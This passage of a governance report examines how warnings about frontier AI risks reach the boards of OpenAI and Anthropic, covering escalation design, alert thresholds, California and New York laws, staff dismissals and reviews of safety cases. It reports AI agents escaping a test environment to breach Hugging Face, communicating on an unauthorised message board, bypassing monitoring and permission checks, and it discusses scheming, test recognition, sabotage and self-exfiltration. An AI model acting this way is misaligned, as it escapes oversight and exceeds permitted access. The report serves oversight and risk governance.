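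Jain belongs to management, so this evidence indicates that management stopped the model. The committee may still have influenced the decision, because managers who expect directors to reject a model with poor test results may withdraw it before the committee's final review. Outsiders would then see no vote, and they could not tell whether the managers expected a rejection or would have been just as careful without the directors.

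Anthropic's delay had even less to do with a published threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Because this condition concerns a safeguard, a board could in principle turn it into a control indicator with a limit.

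The announcement would have surprised anyone who relied on the prospectus. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The delay may still be too short to matter much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Amodei's position makes it hard to separate the board's decisions from management's. He is the chief executive, a director, and one of the seven founders whose shares elect three of the directors. A chief executive who chooses to delay training can usually end the delay too. Directors could make the delay firmer by recording what has to improve before training starts and requiring a vote if managers want to start without that improvement.

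### When the committee learned of the July incident

There appears to be no public record of when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learned that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July 2026, so the directors could have first learned of it from the news that day. OpenAI's technical report has sections on how staff detected the agents and how the company will organise its response to future incidents, but none on informing directors.

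OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from the test environment, or whether the committee took part in the decisions that followed. The two employees who warned, months before the Hugging Face incident, that tests lacked proper monitoring had emailed top executives. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, thinks management should go and the board should be liable if it does nothing, but the news report he quotes does not show that the directors knew of the emails.

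Knowing when the committee learned about the agents' message board would show which part of the system failed. If it knew in late May, it had six weeks to ask for the tests to stop but failed to act. If it first heard in the second half of July, it was too late to ask. In either case, adding an indicator to its quarterly papers would not help much.

The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would also have been little use in this incident, because the agents were running in a test and no release was pending. Kolter's testimony about a "final review" suggests that the committee examines a model most closely shortly before release, but these models did their damage earlier. The California Attorney General secured broader authority for the committee, which covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. The committee could therefore have demanded that OpenAI monitor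 its hacking tests as closely as its other work, but only if the directors had known that it wasn't doing so.

### Independence and expertise

Few boards in any industry have directors as well qualified for this work as Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His saying so on the day he joined suggests that he was not chosen only to reassure the public.

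Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Taken literally, these figures imply that the yearly risk rises to about 6% in the second and third years. They cover AI development as a whole, not OpenAI alone. Christiano presents them as subjective beliefs and does not claim to have a model that could produce precise estimates. A dashboard's risk model would depend on similar judgements, but his estimate at least lets other directors see the judgement and ask what would change it.

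Christiano's appointment also strengthened the committee's independence. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only such director. Both can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

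Most of the nonprofit's other directors still serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The campaign's lawyers, who had opposed the restructuring as a loss for the public, do not show that any director voted for an unsafe release because of a business interest. The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions may help, but it governs motives, which outsiders can rarely check.

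A shortage of staff may be a bigger problem than these conflicts. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone working for it on oversight of the company. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to the resources and personnel it reasonably needs, free of charge. Yet Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Even an expert like Christiano has time to read only a limited number of test transcripts between meetings. Without analysts who answer to the committee, its members have to base their questions on what management has chosen to show them.

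Anthropic's trustees have a stronger claim to financial independence than to technical expertise. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, and that their backgrounds include AI safety. In October 2026, one of the five seats was empty, and the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

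That may be less of a weakness than it sounds if the trustees use their right to outside reviews. Bernanke does not need to know how to test a model to notice that someone has quietly raised a limit. An outside reviewer can examine the technical details, and the company cannot simply pick a friendly one because the trustees must approve its choice. However, the founders helped to select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

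Secrecy makes all of these claims hard to test. The agreement governing Anthropic's trust is not public, loops notes, and neither is the contract behind the OpenAI committee's approval right. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because details of a dangerous capability or a security weakness could help an attacker. But OpenAI could withhold those details and still disclose how many models its committee has reviewed, how long each delay lasted and when it learned of each serious incident. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include much of this in the first of the annual public reports it promised the two attorneys general.

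## How should a warning reach the board?

A serious warning should reach a named director within about a day, without passing through anyone whose work it would interrupt. A board that relies on quarterly papers or phone calls won't hear of an incident until management next reports or someone decides to call.

### The six parts of an escalation design

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority to act on it. A company has to settle six things in advance, because nobody will have time to negotiate them during an incident. The table shows rules the invented AI company could adopt for one kind of incident, where an agent in a hacking test reaches the internet without permission.

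| Part | The invented company's rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One case that is confirmed or that nobody can explain | Staff see the problem and nobody has to decide anything |
| Who may raise it | Monitoring software, any employee or contractor, or an outsider who writes to the security address | An accountant says nothing because no procedure calls for a report, as at Société Générale |
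| Who must receive it | The on-call security engineer and the head of internal audit; then the chair of the board's safety committee, unless the engineer proves the alert false | The warning stops with a manager who would lose by it |
| Deadline | 30 minutes for the engineer, 24 hours for a one-page note to the chair | Directors hear about it after the damage |
| If nobody answers | The test stops, and the note goes to the committee's deputy chair | The work continues by default, as OpenAI's test did after the alert of 27 June |
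| Record | Times, names, decisions and reasons, in a log that neither the testers nor the agents can change | Directors depend on a colleague's memory, as they did after some informal escalations in Australia |

Suppose the software detects a forbidden connection at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning. By 2:40 the engineer has not explained it, so the test stops. At nine, the head of the testing team blames a routine software update and asks to restart. The engineer compares the traffic with the update service's records and finds that three of the four connections match. That afternoon the chair reads the note and asks which other tests use the same network. Two do, and the company pauses them too. On Thursday engineers find and close the gap that allowed the fourth connection, and on Friday the chair agrees in writing to a restart.

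If the fourth connection had also been harmless, the company would have lost several days of testing to a false alarm. Most alerts will be false alarms, so the board needs to know how many unnecessary pauses it should accept.

### Stopping when the alert is probably false

Let p be the chance that a disaster follows if work continues after an alert, C the cost of the disaster and c the cost of a pause. If the pause would prevent the disaster, stopping is worthwhile when p × C is greater than c, or in other words when p is greater than c/C. (If the pause would prevent only half of such disasters, p has to be twice as high.)

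If a disaster would cost $5 billion and a pause costs $2 million, pausing breaks even when the chance of disaster is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. The indicator in the earlier false-alarm example was wrong 56 times out of 57, but its red reading still meant a 1.8% chance of danger. If each danger led to disaster, that would be 45 times the break-even level. The same reading would not justify cancelling a product at a cost of $500 million, because cancelling breaks even only at a 10% chance of disaster. To decide on a pause, the company only has to judge whether the chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,500, not estimate it exactly. It can therefore pause at once and decide whether to cancel after an investigation has raised or lowered its estimate.

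The same arithmetic helps set the trigger. Suppose that without alerts the company would face a 2% yearly chance of the $5 billion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million a year. It can choose a sensitive trigger or a strict one.

| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a year | 100 | 5 |
| Share of disasters it would prevent | 90% | 50% |
| Expected loss prevented | $90 million | $50 million |
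| Net benefit if a pause costs $200,000 | $70 million | $49 million |
| Net benefit if a pause costs $1 million | −$10 million | $45 million |

The sensitive trigger's 95 extra alerts prevent another $40 million of expected loss, so they are worthwhile if a pause costs less than about $420,000. If engineers make pauses cheaper, for instance by letting a test resume from where it stopped, the board can set a more sensitive trigger, which may improve safety more than a better indicator would.

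### Tired staff and release dates

The calculation assumes that people act on every alert, but they rarely do when most alerts are false. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices needed no response from staff. It had received reports of 80 deaths linked to alarms over three and a half years. The chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon testified that managers had set the rig's general alarm not to sound automatically because they did not want false alarms to wake the crew.

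In the example, if staff ignore some of the sensitive trigger's alerts and don't pause, its costs and benefits shrink together. Once they ignore more than 30%, its net benefit falls below the strict trigger's $49 million, assuming they still respond to all five of the strict trigger's alerts. If they ignore half, its net benefit is $35 million.

A release date also favors the strict trigger because it raises the cost of each pause. The choice also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. If the company itself would bear only 5% of the harm, the disaster would cost it $250 million instead of $5 billion. The sensitive trigger would then save the company $4.5 million a year for $20 million of pauses, while the strict one would save it $2.5 million for $1 million. A careful manager acting in good faith to protect the company's money would choose the strict trigger. Directors therefore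 have good reason to set the trigger themselves and to count harm to outsiders when they do.

Directors can't deal with 100 alerts a year, and they don't need to. If engineers prove 95 of them false within the half hour, the chair hears about only five. The danger is that staff under pressure may dismiss a real alert by accepting an explanation that is merely plausible. Internal auditors can check for this by re-examining a random sample of the dismissed alerts. If staff wrongly cleared a tenth of the 95, a sample of 20 would include at least one mistake about nine times out of ten.

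### What carries the warning

The example combines several designs that companies and regulators have used separately, and each has failed in a recognisable way.

Under a 1991 law, American bank supervisors must tighten restrictions on a bank as its capital falls through fixed thresholds, and they normally have to close it at the lowest one. GAO concluded in 2011 that these thresholds had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2008. Capital tends to fall only after a bank's loans have gone bad, so the thresholds reacted late. A board's amber and red levels also react late when they are based on lagging indicators.

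An automatic stop takes the decision away from people who might hesitate. In March 2020, American stock exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes on four separate days after prices had fallen 7%, and trading resumed each time. In January 2016, China's exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the limit could trap them. Engineers could similarly rush risky work through before an indicator turns red, or split it into pieces that each stay below the trigger. They have less reason to do this if they expect a short stop than if they expect one that lasts for weeks.

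Another approach is to give somebody inside the company a way to report to the directors that management does not control. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, adapts the standard model for this to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the people who build and run the models and manage the risks of their own work. The second is specialists, such as a risk or compliance team, who advise and check the first. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to the executives it examines. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett doubts that internal audit would be sufficient, but presents it as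 an obvious first step.

Some evidence suggests that the reporting line matters. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. They could not show that the reporting line caused the better returns, since well-run banks may be more likely to choose that arrangement. The fraud at the telephone company WorldCom shows the mechanism better. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the company's head of internal audit, found billions of dollars of false accounting entries. The finance chief asked her to delay the audit. She went instead to the chair of the board's audit committee, and within about two weeks the company had dismissed the finance chief and announced the fraud. By then the false entries went back more than a year.

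Internal audit fails when directors do not read its reports, as with Commonwealth Bank's Red reports on money laundering. It is also slow, because auditors usually follow an annual plan. They are better placed to discover that hacking tests are unmonitored than to respond when an agent escapes from one. Schuett's three lines of defense would therefore have been more useful in the months before the Hugging Face breach than in the final two weeks.

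Staff can also warn directors through a confidential channel. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a supplier of such channels to American companies, and found that firms whose employees reported more problems internally later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. That supports treating a rise in reports as a sign of health, at least in ordinary businesses. But few employees will trust a channel if the chief executive can order someone to identify them. In 2016, after Barclays received anonymous letters raising concerns about a senior recruit, its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to have the bank's security staff identify the writer. British regulators later fined him about £640,000.

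Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes a June 2024 open letter in which more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for, among other things, an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

### Why not just report everything faster?

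A company could try to make its ordinary risk reports so fast and accurate that it needed no special route for warnings. Banks have been trying to do this for more than a decade. In the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if another firm failed, because the figures were in separate systems. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision responded in January 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239). Under these principles, banks should be able to produce accurate, complete risk data quickly, above all in a crisis, and send clear reports to the right people. The board is responsible for specifying what information it needs.

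The first group of the world's largest banks had until January 2016 to comply. In its progress report of November 2023, the Committee found that only two of 31 banks complied fully with all the principles, and that no principle was met by all 31. It blamed much of this on old and fragmented computer systems, and on boards and executives who had not given the work enough priority. Full compliance is a demanding standard, and many of the other 29 had made substantial progress, but they still fell short after ten years, despite large budgets and pressure from supervisors.

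An AI company is younger and simpler than a global bank, so it may find it easier to add up its risks, but banks at least knew which quantities they were trying to add up. OpenAI did not work out how often its agents communicated without authorisation until after the breach. A single grave event can be reported without adding anything up. An engineer's note about one connection can reach a director long before the company could calculate a reliable rate for the quarter.

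### What the law required in late 2026

Most laws on reporting AI incidents require companies to tell regulators, not their directors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet their obligations under the AI Act.

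| | Deadline for telling the authorities | What has to reach the board | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Oversight of the gravest risks belongs to a board committee or an independent body; no deadline for warning it | Lists not retaliating among the signs of a healthy risk culture |
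| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Staff reports from the anonymous channel, every quarter | Bars retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | Nothing among its main duties | None of its own |

The EU Code comes closest to a full design for getting warnings to the board. It calls for companies to make different people responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking the risks, and suggests a head of internal audit for the checking. This division closely resembles Schuett's three lines. But a company could satisfy the Code with a committee that meets four times a year.

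California's deadlines are less strict than they look because they apply only to critical safety incidents, which SB 53 divides into four categories: harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage; theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury; loss of control that results in death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has come to harm. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the company would not have to report it under the theft category, whereas the EU Code would require a report within five days. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so in California it could count only under the fourth category. That category excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed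 to elicit" it, and lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion covers the breach.

Large developers also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The act does not require directors to see it first. A board could insist on this, and it would add almost no work because the company has to write the summary anyway.

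The only clear duty to inform directors covers concerns raised by staff. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who raised a concern every month, and share the reports and the company's responses with the board every quarter. Directors therefore see concerns that management might have preferred to settle quietly. However, a report from early July might not reach them until the end of September, far too late for an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

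SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is also limited. The Institute for Law & AI finds that, for warnings about catastrophic risks that break no law, the act covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and courts may have to decide who belongs to that group. The act leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although AI companies use both for safety tests. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the act. An employee who sues can also win damages, which may deter a company more than the penalty.

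New York's deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main duties listed by the law firm Davis Polk are to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report incidents, all of which send information outside the company. The final version of the law has no whistleblower protections or third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The lack of whistleblower protections matters less than it might, because New York's general employment law already covers contractors and protects people who report a danger to public safety even if it breaks no law.

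New York could still impose duties on directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers already require the head of information security to report serious problems to the board promptly. The department may not have the power or the wish to write a similar rule for AI companies, but it could use this one as a model.

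### The dismissals at OpenAI

A warning channel is useful only if people believe they can use it safely. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks at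 the time, since police had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. These are consistent with a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely.

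The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator that examined the breach. He says the company told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

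The documents that could settle this are private, and both accounts may be partly right. An employee can break a rule about information while trying to make a model safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. A company that worries about theft of its models must also be able to dismiss employees who leak.

For the people still working at OpenAI, it matters more whether they can tell in advance what is allowed. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was writing its policies for the breach investigation while the investigation was under way, but OpenAI calls the policies clear. Employees may also remember that in 2024 the company dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he was dismissed for sharing a safety document with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers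 accused of sharing confidential material*). A cautious employee could conclude from either episode that talking to outside experts is dangerous even when it is part of the job.

SB 53 would give that employee little protection. It covers warnings to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR or other research organisations. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November.

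A board can reduce the damage without deciding who was right. It can ask for a written rule on what staff may tell outside evaluators, and for an anonymous survey on whether they feel safe reporting problems, like the one that found such a gap between senior and middle managers at Commonwealth Bank. It can also require the head of internal audit to review the dismissal of anyone in a safety role before it takes effect, because people whose job is to report bad news should not depend entirely on those the news is about. For the same reason, bank supervisors have long expected a board or its risk committee to approve the removal of a chief risk officer.

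## What can written judgement add to the numbers?

An indicator can only track a danger that somebody has thought to measure. In writing, staff can describe a danger nobody has measured, explain that two safeguards depend on the same password, or admit that a reassuring number is probably wrong. But a written argument can also reassure people without good reason, as one did before a British military aircraft caught fire in 2006.

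| Form | How people produce it | What it can show that an indicator cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative risk report | Staff describe each danger, the evidence and the safeguards, then rate the risk that remains | Doubt about a measurement, such as a test that has become too easy |
| Scenario analysis | Specialists meet, work out how a disaster could unfold, and estimate its frequency and cost | A mechanism that has never caused a loss |
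| Reverse stress test | Staff assume that the disaster has happened and work back to its causes | A cause that several risks share |
| Safety case | Engineers divide the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and give evidence for each | The step in the reasoning with the weakest support |
| Recorded dissent | Someone who disagrees writes down why, and the decision-makers answer in writing | A disagreement that an agreed rating would hide |

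### From a stolen model back to its causes

British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since 2010. In an ordinary stress test, a bank chooses a shock and calculates the damage, so it can choose one it expects to survive. In a reverse test, it has to assume that it has failed and work out what could have caused the failure.

Suppose the invented company's directors ask for such a test. The test starts with a scenario in which a stranger proves that they have a full copy of the best model's weights. For that to happen, a person or an AI agent must have been able to read the files, send them out of the network and avoid notice for long enough to finish.

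If the weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them takes about 18 days over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, but less than four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second. A security team that reviews outgoing traffic once a day would probably catch the slow copy and miss the fast one. Directors should therefore ask for the speed of the fastest route out of the network, which is missing from their dashboard because the security row counts only overdue repairs.

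Other steps lead to questions that a director without technical training could ask. The examples in the table all concern Anthropic, largely because it has disclosed so much. They draw on The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

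| What must have gone wrong | What a director could ask | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had access they should not have had | Which employees, contractors and agents can reach our best models, and who last checked the list? | Contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work |
| An agent worked unwatched | Which agents near the weights can skip monitoring or permission checks? | Old instructions let agents do both in a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources; staff noticed after an agent deleted other jobs |
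| Staff never saw the alarm | How many real alarms do we discard along with the false ones? | A second round of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases lost most of the real ones |
| A closed test environment was open | Who checks from outside that it is closed? | Models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment run by another company |
| The thief was stronger than the defences | Which attackers does our security plan not try to stop? | Anthropic's plan does not aim to stop national governments |

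None of these incidents led to the theft of weights. If the directors instead start from a disaster in which an agent is running a copy of itself on machines the company doesn't control, they arrive at several of the same questions. Their dashboard has separate rows for theft and unauthorised actions, and both could be green while one unmonitored cluster exposes the company to both disasters. Monitoring that cluster would reduce both risks.

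A reverse stress test gives no probability, and people can only work back from a failure to causes they can imagine. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how likely each was. When the list left out several major causes, people, including experienced mechanics, raised their estimate for "all other problems" by far too little.

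In its reports on misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), Anthropic analyses eight routes to disaster, including a model copying itself out of the company and a model poisoning its successor's training data. Anthropic argues that these eight are enough to judge the overall risk. Mowshowitz disagrees, because the company prepared its defences with those routes in mind, so its success against them is little evidence of how it would cope with a route it had not listed.

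### When experts put numbers on a story

In scenario analysis, experts also estimate how likely the scenario is. Banks relied heavily on such estimates under the advanced measurement approach (AMA) but could rarely check them. In its 2011 guidelines for the approach, the Basel Committee told banks to guard against bias, including bias from the wish to hold less capital.

The form experts fill in can also bias their estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people who divide probability among a list of options tend towards giving each an equal share. Suppose a bank's form has four frequency bands, one of which is "less than once in 1,000 years". An expert who knew nothing about the risk and divided probability equally would put 25% on that band. If the bank split the band in two, the same expert would put 40% on the two halves together. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias in Fox and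 Clemen's experiments, but leading specialists in decision analysis still showed it. Experts know least about events nobody has seen, and banks most need estimates for those events. Neither Fox and Clemen nor Fischhoff and colleagues studied bank workshops, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026, when it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had become too good for most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

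METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 participants first gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Four then chose the lowest option and the fifth never answered directly, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

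METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research. A board that saw only the shared conclusion would have missed this disagreement about the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

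### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A safety case should expose weak reasoning of this kind, because the people who write it have to set out every step. But they often want to conclude that the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books.

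Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In passages reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concludes that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. By the earlier arithmetic, a yearly risk of up to 9.5% is still plausible after 30 years without a disaster.

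Haddon-Cave found that when BAE Systems presented its work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. A simple count would have exposed the problem. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed general faults of military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and "prior assumptions of safety". He had already proposed renaming them "Risk Cases".

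One bad safety case does not discredit the method. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends safety cases against criticism from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, arguing that they make companies take more responsibility for managing their own risks. But Sujan and colleagues (2016), who compared the use of safety cases across industries, cite studies that found little evidence that they work as a tool for regulators.

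### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm inside the company: hiding its actions as well as the most skilled humans could, and understanding its own situation. A model that lacked either one would therefore be safe in this respect. Their tests suggested that Gemini lacked both.

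*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the argument for about a day a week over three months. They praised it for being unusually explicit but disputed most of its steps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

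The reviewers' most interesting objection was that severe harm may not require much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, and both events were accidents, which require no concealment. But a model that sabotaged a system with a change that looked like an ordinary mistake might not need exceptional stealth either.

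Barrett and colleagues thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. In one they criticise its reliance on tests, and in another its reliance on human oversight. In the third, they argue that testing a product is not enough unless someone also checks the organisation that makes it.

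The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so private documents may fill some of these gaps. The reviewers also could not establish whether anyone had used the safety case in deciding to release the model. A director would want to know that first, because a safety case written after a decision, or separately from it, cannot have influenced it.

### What Anthropic got wrong in February

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, and issued its first full Risk Report in February 2026.

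METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also examined Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, grading each main claim on its reasoning, its evidence and whether the reviewers agreed. They accepted the overall rating of "very low but not negligible". They mainly disputed the tests of the model's behaviour, which they thought might miss problems because the model could recognise a test. They were also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals.

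METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is better evidence about the model's abilities than about rare catastrophes, since the public would probably have noticed a dramatic new ability.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a danger that it had missed in its February report. The Next Web reports that for eleven months the company's filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from the people it paid to rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated some 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logging. Tests of the filters could not have revealed this, because a filter that passes every test can still be switched off elsewhere.

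Anthropic used a model to search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic set aside those from its own teams and from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and wrote that other unknown gaps were now more likely. No indicator would have produced this useful admission, but it came six months late, and the February report had been reassuring partly because Anthropic had not thought of this group of users.

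The same August report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to reflect its uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's trustees had not asked for an outside review of the report.

Outsiders can also write the assessment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. A director at one of these companies could use the report to compare their company with the others, although METR depended on what each company agreed to show it.

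### The slide about Columbia's wing

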